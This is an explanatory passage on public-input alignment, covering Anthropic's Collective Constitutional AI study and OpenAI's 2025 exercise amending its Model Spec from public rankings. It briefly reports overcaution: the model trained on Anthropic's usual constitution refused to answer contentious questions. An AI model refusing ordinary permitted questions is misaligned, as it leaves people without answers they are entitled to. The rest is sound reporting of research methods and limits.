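Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public what principles their models should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise that produced the 75 clauses in Sana and colleagues' test. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

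The researchers still made many of the decisions. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They couldn't balance the sample by race, because the recruitment company did not track it. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and removed or rewrote others that were duplicated, offensive, unclear or impossible to put into practice, which left 275 statements.

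To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns and multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores $0.86 \times 0.86 = 0.74$. One with 100% support in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.70, although its average support is almost the same. The cutoff was about 0.72, so the first would pass and the second would fail. This protects each group from being outvoted. But the constitution then mostly contains principles people already agree on, while the choice of raters matters most on questions that divide them.

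Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's usual one. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

The constitution changed the model's behaviour without an obvious loss of ability. Consulting the public may not have been necessary for this, since a few researchers might have written principles with the same effect. The team had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and the benchmark results don't show whether the participants would have preferred the new model.

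OpenAI's 2025 exercise changed a document instead. About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries each ranked four outputs per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI generated three of the four outputs to cover different opinions, much as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The rankings from OpenAI's AI judge agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

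Researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposed amendments to the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for principled or practical reasons. It did not show participants the final proposals or publish measurements of how the amendments affected a model. The 80% figure also depends on the judge, since a different base model might produce different judgments from the same Spec.

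OpenAI had some good reasons to keep the final decision. Participants saw one conversation at a time and couldn't weigh risks that appear only at scale, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political persuasion. But because OpenAI kept the decision, participants supplied evidence about public opinion and did not exercise what Coyne calls authority, which would have required OpenAI to commit in advance to following the result. OpenAI has since said that it is investing in collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In the 2025 exercise, proposals to change rules higher in OpenAI's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.
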